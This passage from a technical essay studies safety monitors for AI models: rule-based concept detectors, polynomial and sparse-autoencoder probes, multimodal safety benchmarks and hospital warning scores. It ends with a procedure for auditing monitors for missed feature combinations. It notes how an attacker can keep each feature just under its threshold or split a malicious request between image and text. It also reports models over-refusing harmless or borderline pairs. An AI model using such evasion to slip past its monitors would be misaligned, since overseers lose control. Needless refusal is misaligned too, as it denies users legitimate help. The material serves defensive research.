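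Using only the text and no rule definitions, GPT-4 caught 92% of harmful dialogues on average and raised almost no false alarms, while GAVEL caught 94%. When GPT-4 received the definitions, it flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues. The election rule is very broad, because a neutral article about a candidate contains both "create content" and "electoral politics". GAVEL flagged only 1% of the same dialogues, so its detector must have been stricter than the written rule.

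GAVEL did much better than GPT-4 in a separate test on covert advertising, where a model promoted a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. GAVEL's rule combined healthcare, deception or promotion, and trust-building or role-playing. GAVEL caught 73% of 250 such dialogues, while GPT-4 caught 24%. GAVEL also flagged one of 100 harmless dialogues, and GPT-4 flagged none.

Rozenfeld and colleagues don't compare their conjunctions with single-element rules, so their results don't show how much requiring several elements helps. Removing a required element never reduces the number of dialogues a rule catches. If a rule requires three elements and the detector independently finds each in 95% of harmful dialogues, the rule catches only 86% of them. The conjunction is worth this loss if it prevents enough false alarms. Requiring other elements alongside "ethnic or racial identity"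 probably does, because that element should also be present in harmless questions about history. But "hate speech" alone might separate the racist dialogues from the harmless ones almost as well as the full rule, and the other elements would then mainly identify the kind of hate speech. Testing this would require no new training because the detectors already exist.

They also tested rules that a program wrote for other data sets. These rules caught between 76% and 98% of harmful examples, but the researchers report no false-alarm rates, so it is hard to judge how good the rules are.

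### Probes with interactions between activations

GAVEL combines concepts after a detector has found them. A probe can also combine the activations directly. The polynomial classifiers of Oldfield and colleagues start from a linear probe and add products of activations:

w0 + (sum of wi·zi) + (sum of wij·zi·zj) + (sum of wijk·zi·zj·zk) + …

The second sum covers pairs of activations, the third covers triples, and the models in the main tests go up to products of five. With 5,376 activations there are 14.4 million different pairs and about 26 billion triples, too many for each to have its own weight. The method therefore computes 64 weighted sums for each degree k, raises each to the power k, and adds the results using another set of weights. The whole model has 1,381,889 learned numbers, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

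Powers of weighted sums can express conditions that no additive score can. For example, the squared sum (a − b)² expresses XOR for yes/no features a and b, because it is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise.

Training adds one degree at a time and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. The monitor can therefore stop after the linear probe if a request is clearly harmful or harmless, and calculate the higher terms only for doubtful cases. Oldfield and colleagues found that this often matched the full model's performance with little more computation than the linear probe alone.

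They tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless requests, many written to deceive safety systems. The table gives F1 scores, which equal 100 only if a monitor has no misses and no false alarms.

| Language model | Linear probe | Pairs only | Small neural network | Polynomial, up to degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
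| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On average, the polynomial beat the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points, but on Gemma it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate for some categories, including requests for private information about individuals. The gain was also larger on ToxicChat, a data set that the probes weren't trained on, where the polynomial raised the F1 score from 46.3 to 57.7 and reduced the share of harmless requests flagged from 12.5% to 8.0%. On another new data set, of texts from OpenAI, the F1 score rose only from 66.3 to 69.0.

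These results suggest that a single weighted sum of activations is enough to recognise most harmful requests in this data. Combinations of concepts may still matter, because a language model combines information from many words before the layer that the probe reads. If an earlier layer has already combined "email" and "asks for a password" into something like "phishing", a linear probe can detect that combination without multiplying activations together.

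The polynomial can be broken down to show how much each pair of neurons contributed to an alarm. In an example from Oldfield and colleagues, a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 with the linear and pairwise terms. The pairs that raised the score most included neurons 4830 and 2483, and neurons 4830 and 4916. Each of these pairs added about 0.005, or 0.03% of the total. This explanation is exact but of little practical use, because the neurons have no names and the score is a sum of millions of tiny effects. The researchers acknowledge that these combinations are hard for people to read.

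### Sparse-autoencoder features as detectors

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations using a large set of new features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can name. In the common design, a feature's value is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. Checking whether a feature is active is therefore an oblique test on the activations. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its weights without labelled examples of the concept.

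The simplest readable monitor puts a threshold on one feature. A k-sparse probe selects k features and trains a linear classifier on them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared k-sparse probes that use sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary probes, across 113 yes/no classification tasks. The sparse probes mostly used 16 or 128 features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the sparse probes did better than the ordinary ones on 2.2% of the tasks.

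An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this on 60 tasks by taking each feature's highest value over all tokens, which raised the features' win rate to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in that comparison still used only the last token. When the probes could also learn which tokens to weight, the features' win rate fell to 8.7%. The features also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unequal in size or labels were wrong.

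Probes generally performed better with more features, but more features also make them harder to read. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) used 1,024 features in its autoencoder probes because earlier work had found that improvements taper off only at around 512. A weighted sum of 1,024 named features is hardly easier to check than a weighted sum of 5,376 unnamed activations.

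A single feature can work very well on familiar data and fail on other data. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. GAVEL's elements did better in a similar test. They were trained on English texts, but the rules for four categories caught between 86% and 98% of harmful dialogues in Spanish and Mandarin, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%.

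Feature names can also be misleading. Language models often generate them from examples of text that activates the feature. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its generated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Another, described as responding to strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, apparently because of an accidental pattern in the data. A rule that used either description would seem clear, but readers would misunderstand what it tests.

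A single feature did beat a full probe in one case. The task was to recognise ungrammatical sentences, in a data set where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, one feature was more accurate than both an ordinary probe and a probe on 128 features, likely because a single feature is too inflexible to learn the errors in the labels.

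The usual ways of selecting features have the same weakness as greedy tree learning. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the features whose average values differ most between the two classes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the mutual information between a feature's activity and the label, which is the information gain of a single split. If the danger is the XOR of two balanced, independent features, both measures are zero for each feature, so neither measure gives a reason to select them. Even if both were selected, the linear classifier on top couldn't express XOR. If the danger is the conjunction "a and b", both features score well and a weighted sum is enough.

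Rules over autoencoder features could avoid the second problem, but someone would still have to find the right features. Rozenfeld and colleagues suggest autoencoders as another way to detect GAVEL's elements, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest using autoencoder features in their polynomials so that people can interpret the products. Both leave this to future work.

For rare dangers, the choice between a rule and a probe also depends on the available examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than an equal number of negatives and positives, raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. They caution that spam is a simple concept for modern language models, so the result may not apply to more complex misbehaviour. A GAVEL rule needs examples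 of its elements but not of the danger, so a team with only three real incidents could write the rule by hand and use all three to test it.

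## Whether single-feature monitors miss dangerous combinations

The claim that readable monitors miss dangerous combinations rests on four premises:

1. The monitor judges features one at a time.
2. The danger is a combination of the features that the monitor measures.
3. A close approximation of the combination needs more rules than people can follow.
4. The errors that remain fall on cases that matter.

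If all four are true of a monitor, its owner has to accept either a less readable monitor or one that misses some of the dangers it was supposed to catch. If any of the four is false, the monitor may still miss dangers, but for another reason.

### One feature at a time

Most rule systems let rules combine tests, so the first premise is false of them. Trees combine tests along their paths, rule lists combine them through the order of their rules, and all nine of GAVEL's rules require at least two elements. Such a monitor can still lack a rule it needs, because nobody thought of it or the learning algorithm did not select it, but adding the rule fixes this.

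Some monitors do fit the premise, such as a box monitor with one box per class, which compares each neuron with its own range. Teams can also build an any-alarm monitor unintentionally. For example, a company might run one filter on the text of each message and another on the attached image, and block the message if either filter flags it. Each filter may be a large neural network that is very good at combining words or pixels, but together they are still an any-alarm monitor with two features. They pass every message whose text and image are each acceptable on their own.

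### Dangers that are combinations

A team that knows about a dangerous combination can define a feature for it, as with "sensitivity plus exposure" in the company agent example. A single test on that feature can then catch the danger, so the second premise fails. But this only works for combinations known in advance, and a monitor is most useful against dangers its designers didn't foresee in detail. The need for a new feature also shows that testing the original features separately wasn't enough.

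The best evidence that dangerous combinations occur outside invented examples comes from pairs of images and texts. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) presents a data set that Facebook AI designed so that neither the picture nor the caption alone would be enough to identify a hateful meme. For hateful memes, the designers looked for a replacement picture or caption that would make the meme harmless. If a stands for the original picture and b for the original caption, the hateful meme is case 11 of the condition "a and b", and the harmless versions are cases 01 and 10. No any-alarm monitor can express this condition, because a filter triggered by the original picture or caption alone also blocks the harmless version that keeps it.

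*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that in the balanced evaluation sets, 40% of the memes are hateful only through the combination of image and caption, and 10% are hateful through one of the two alone. Another 40% are harmless partners of hateful memes, half with the same caption and half with the same image. The last 10% are unrelated harmless memes. A classifier that reads only captions must give a hateful meme and its same-caption partner the same label, so it gets one of the two wrong. If every partner is in the same set as its hateful meme, such a classifier can't exceed 80% accuracy.

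*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that the best methods at the time reached only 64.73% accuracy, well below humans. It describes the third-place entry among 3,173 participants in Facebook's competition. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) still found that models using both image and text consistently beat models using only one, on the competition's data set and two others.

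The task is still hard for general-purpose models. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested leading models, chosen in April 2026, on 354 memes from HarMeme, a related dataset. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 78.8% correctly with an AUC of 0.78, and Kimi K2.6 ranked harmful memes above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. Not all of these memes depend on a combination, so the results don't show why the task is hard.

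### Single signals against joint ones

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) separates the two difficulties with a newer data set of 8,187 pairs, each made up of a real image and a short text. People labelled the image alone, the text alone and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that mentions a harmful subject without encouraging harm. One example pairs a photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each part is safe alone, but together they suggest that the writer is thinking of suicide.

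Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 models to assign the same labels, and broke down the results for five of them by type of pair. These five were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe. When the image and text were each safe but the pair was unsafe, they were right only 20% to 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. This second group may contain only about 42 cases, because it accounts for 126 comparisons between two annotators, and three annotators labeling one case produce three comparisons. With 42 cases, an accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

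The results for the whole data set are more precise. They show the percentage of correct labels:

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Image and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 79.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL 7B | 65.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5VL 32B | 67.6 | 80.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5VL 72B | 69.8 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

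Every model is least accurate on the pairs, but some drop is expected because a model can misjudge either part. If Gemini 2.5's errors on images and texts were independent, it would judge both parts correctly 58% of the time, and its accuracy on pairs is higher than that. The same is true of every model in the table except GPT-4o. Better evidence of trouble with combinations is that in 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both parts correctly. For a model with Gemini 2.5's accuracy, that would be about 12% of all pairs. These errors include false alarms and confusions with "borderline", so the 34% doesn't measure missed dangers alone.

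VLSU also shows that a monitor can fail because of its features, whatever its rules. A safe image and a safe text can form a pair that is safe, borderline or unsafe. If a monitor receives only the two labels, its features are inadequate in Quinlan's sense, and no tree can separate the rooftop message from a holiday photograph with a cheerful caption. With finer features, such as "high place" and "mentions falling", a rule with two tests could flag the message, but it would also flag some harmless remarks about views from towers.

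A single feature is still enough to identify most of the unsafe pairs in this data set. Of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, 2,401 have a text that is unsafe by itself, and Palaskar and colleagues found that an unsafe text always makes the pair unsafe. With perfect labels for the texts, a single-feature test would therefore catch 89% of the unsafe pairs without a false alarm. The researchers chose this mix, so the figure is not an estimate of the share in ordinary use. But a monitor could score well on the whole set and still miss every danger that depends on a combination.

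Older tests had this weakness to a greater degree. *VLSBench* (2024) trained models on text alone to refuse unsafe requests, which was enough to do well on several safety tests that supposedly required both image and text, because the wording of the requests revealed the danger. For *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore built safety cases in which each part carries little risk by itself, and had people check them. The full set of 7,405 image-text pairs also covers needless refusals, social bias and invented facts.

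For about a quarter of the pairs, including all the safety cases, Liu and colleagues also had Gemini write one sentence that expresses what the image and text mean together. The 16 models they tested often handled the sentence better than the pair. *MSTS* (2025) reports the same for two models, using 400 unsafe prompts and text-only versions of them. Given the sentence, a model doesn't have to read the image or connect it with the text, so the gap doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. Liu and colleagues considered the models' scores unsatisfactory even on the sentences, which suggests that some of the dangers are hard to recognise in any form.

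### What tests of learned models can show about rules

These benchmarks all test learned models that receive the image and the text together, not monitors made of rules. They show that people can construct dangers of this kind and mostly agree about them. In VLSU, two annotators gave the same label 82.5% of the time when both parts were safe and the pair was unsafe. But the benchmarks don't measure how common such dangers are or whether rules would do worse than the models did.

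The VLSU results weaken the case for replacing the rules with a learned model. A neural network can represent combinations that a short rule list can't, but it may not use them. The models in VLSU tended to reject harmless pairs whenever one part looked unsafe, much as an any-alarm monitor would. Instructing them to consider the image, then the text, then both together raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4, but barely changed the stronger models' scores. Even when the models only had to separate unsafe pairs from all others, the best F1 score was 74.6, compared with 91 for individual annotators.

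Changing the instructions mostly shifted the balance between misses and false alarms. When instructed to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused to answer 90.8% of the unsafe pairs and 62.4% of the borderline ones, which it should have answered. When instructed to be helpful, it refused 53.9% and 10.4%, respectively. An operator who moves a threshold in a readable monitor faces a similar trade-off but can calculate it beforehand.

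### More rules than people can follow

Whether the third premise holds depends mostly on how many features matter at once. For the company agent's two scores, a tree with 13 leaves brings the error below 1%. If people can follow a tree with about 30 leaves along the boundary, each of those leaves spans about 3% of a feature's range when two features matter, 18% with three, 43% with five and 69% with ten, ignoring constants. With ten features, the tree can hardly split most of them even once.

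A small tree can still work if the operator can tolerate some error, if only two or three of the features matter, or if real cases avoid the part of the boundary that needs the most leaves. A team can check all three conditions on its own data, but logs of normal operation are weak evidence about the third, because dangerous actions may fall in different places from ordinary ones. The team also has to measure error on the dangerous cases separately, because they may be too rare to affect the overall error rate.

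A more basic weakness of the premise is that it assumes a single tree of single-feature tests. A sum such as "sensitivity plus exposure over 1.5" or a count such as "at least 11 of 21 warning signs" also fits on one line, so the premise holds only for teams that insist on single-feature trees. Nobody has measured well how much people can follow, because the available user evidence covers only the size of one kind of tree.

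### Errors on cases that matter

A staircase's errors are close to the boundary. In the company agent example, the limit on the total is 1.5, and the five-leaf tree flags every action with a total above 1.6. If harm grows gradually with the total, the tree misses only the least harmful of the dangerous actions.

An any-alarm monitor makes worse mistakes. With both thresholds at 0.9, it passes an action that scores 0.9 on both features, though the total of 1.8 is far over the limit, and flags a harmless action that scores 0.95 and 0.05. Overall, the monitor misses 36% of the dangerous actions and flags 12.6% of the safe ones.

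Other checks may catch what the monitor lets through. If a second check misses 20% of dangerous actions, and its misses are independent of the first monitor's, only 7.2% of dangerous actions pass both. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the second check compares the same two scores with looser limits, it adds nothing, because every action that passes the first monitor also passes the second. A reviewer who reads the whole action, or a rule on the sum of the two scores, would be more useful.

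The fourth premise is strongest when someone is trying to evade the monitor. An attacker who knows the limits can keep each feature just inside its range, so the gap matters even if ordinary actions rarely land in it. The safety cases in CSR-Bench simulate this by splitting a malicious request between the image and the text. The random empty corners of a neuron monitor matter for the same reason, if an attacker can reach them.

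### One extreme sign or the total: evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have used real patients' data to compare an alarm based on one extreme value with an alarm based on a total score. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives up to three points each for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, and two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Staff call a doctor if the total is 5 or more. Under the 2012 guidance, they also called a doctor if any single sign scored 3.

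*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) worked out what each rule would have done at a hospital trust in Portsmouth, using 942,887 sets of measurements from 45,678 hospital stays over 488 days. It looked for death, cardiac arrest or unexpected admission to intensive care within 24 hours. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) followed 511 frail older patients in three Belgian hospitals and counted a wider range of events, including urgent treatment, within 12 hours.

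| Study | Alarm rule | Alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | Total of 5 or more | 220 a day | 93.6% |
| Jarvis and colleagues | Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 | 307 a day | 96.3% |
| Baeyens and colleagues | Total of 5 or more | 523 in all | 30.3% |
| Baeyens and colleagues | Total of 5 or more, or any sign scoring 3 | 879 in all | 35.7% |

The two studies' detection rates aren't comparable. The Portsmouth study counted an event as detected if at least one measurement in the preceding 24 hours would have raised an alarm. The Belgian study counted all measurement sets taken before an event and reported the share that would have raised an alarm.

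In both studies, the single-sign rule catches a little more but adds many false alarms. In Portsmouth, it would have added 87 alarms a day and caught about one more patient every 11 days, or roughly 1,000 extra alarms for each extra detection. The total score alone raised about 74 alarms per detection. In Belgium, the share of alarms that preceded an event fell from 36.5% to 25.6%, so only about one in ten of the added alarms preceded an event.

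Several moderately abnormal signs are often worse than one very abnormal sign. Jarvis and colleagues found that patients with a total score of 3, all from one sign, had about a quarter of the odds of a bad outcome that patients with a total score of 5 had. Their estimate comes from one hospital trust, where nurses could call for help whenever they were worried, perhaps more often for one alarming value than for several slightly abnormal ones. Early treatment of those patients would make the single sign look less dangerous than it is.

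Some results favour the single-sign alarm. In Portsmouth, patients with a temperature of 35.0 degrees or less had a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than patients with a NEWS total of 5, though such low temperatures were rare. The single-sign rule also raised the detection of cardiac arrests by 5.1 percentage points, a larger gain than for the other outcomes. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients in the emergency department* followed 1,586 emergency patients and found that the single-sign system had the strongest association with death and with critical care in the department. A total above 4 on NEWS2, the revised version of NEWS, had the strongest association with intensive care admission. All these alarm rules predicted poorly, with AUCs below 0.7.

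*A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration outperforms the national early warning score (NEWS)* attributes SEWS's advantage partly to a lower activation threshold. But a hospital could also lower the threshold on a total score, so that part of the advantage doesn't come from checking signs individually. Broader comparisons mostly favour total scores. A review for New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission found that weighted totals appear to outperform lists of single triggers. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients With and Without Infection* reports that NEWS distinguished patients who died from other patients better than several other systems, including Between the Flags, an Australian system that relies mainly on single signs.

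This evidence bears on how much weight a monitor should give to one extreme feature. It doesn't show that an additive score has to replace single-sign rules, because the combined NEWS rule is itself an additive score. Counting an extreme sign as 5 points instead of 3, with the same limit of 5, gives the same alarms. Jarvis and colleagues suggest keeping single-sign alarms only for values more extreme than those that now score 3. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) keeps both alarms but rates one sign scoring 3 as low to medium risk and a total of 5 or 6 as medium.

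### Which monitors the argument defeats

All four premises can hold for an any-alarm monitor on the original features. If a danger consists of several middling values, such a monitor either misses it or catches it only by also raising many false alarms. Separate text and image filters have the same problem. So does a neuron monitor with one box per class, to the extent that dangerous inputs fall into the empty parts of the box.

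The argument also defeats a single readable tree when many features matter about equally, provided that the cases really fill the space around the boundary. For other monitors, at least one premise fails:

| Monitor | Premise that fails | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm monitor with a feature for the combination | 2 | Combinations nobody anticipated |
| Tree with two or three relevant features | 3 | Mild cases near the boundary |
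| Additive score | 1, since middling values add up | XOR and other interactions that no sum can express |
| Rule list or set of conjunctions on yes/no features | 1 | Combinations for which it has no rule |

None of these is safe from features that are inadequate or wrongly measured.

### How to audit a monitor for the gap

An auditor can look for missed combinations directly, starting with pairs. A monitor with 23 features, as many as GAVEL has elements, has

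23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs

23 × 22 × 21 / 6 = 1,771 triples

If the features are yes/no and the rules are written out, an auditor can start looking for missed combinations without any test cases. The auditor sets two or three features to "yes" and all others to "no", then checks whether any rule applies. Checked this way, GAVEL's nine rules raise an alarm for nine of the 253 pairs and 207 of the 1,771 triples. Most of the 244 pairs that raise no alarm are harmless, such as taxation and electoral politics. But "threaten" together with an instruction to send money also raises no alarm, although it describes extortion. GAVEL wasn't designed to catch extortion, but a team that wanted to catch it would find the gap by reading the list of pairs that raise no alarm.

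With numerical features, the cases just inside the limits are the most revealing. The auditor raises two features to their limits, keeps the others at ordinary values, and asks an expert whether the result would be dangerous. For the any-alarm monitor with both thresholds at 0.9, a single case with both features at 0.9 reveals the dangerous combination it misses. If low values can also be dangerous, each pair of features has four combinations of high and low limits to check, for a total of 1,012 cases with 23 features.

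These checks concern only the rules. To test the whole monitor, including the detectors that supply its features, the auditor needs real or realistic cases:

1. Go through the pairs with people who know the domain, and keep those that could be dangerous together.
2. For each pair, write cases in which both features stay within their limits but the combination is dangerous.
3. Give each case two harmless partners, as in Hateful Memes, by changing one feature and then the other.
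4. Run all the cases and count the misses and false alarms for each pair separately.
5. For each miss, check whether the detectors reported the features correctly.

A test needs harmless counterparts to its dangerous cases, because a monitor can pass a test made only of dangerous cases by flagging everything. In the VLSU study, the model GLM-4.1V flagged 99.5% of the prompts in MSTS, all of which are unsafe. On VLSU, where about a third of the pairs are unsafe, its accuracy was only 40.8%, and flagging every pair would have scored 33%.

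The team can use the last step to decide what to repair. If a detector reported a feature wrongly, new rules won't help. If the features were right and no rule applied, the team can add one. If a dangerous case and the harmless case paired with it produced identical features, the monitor needs a new feature.

An overall miss rate would hide a pair that the monitor always misses, so each pair needs enough cases of its own. If the monitor misses none of 30 dangerous cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true miss rate for that pair is below about 10%. Testing all 253 pairs takes 7,590 dangerous cases and twice as many harmless partners. If the experts keep only 40 pairs, 1,200 dangerous cases and 2,400 partners are enough. Testing all 1,771 triples would take 53,130 dangerous cases, so most teams would have to choose triples by hand, starting with those an attacker could most easily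 assemble.
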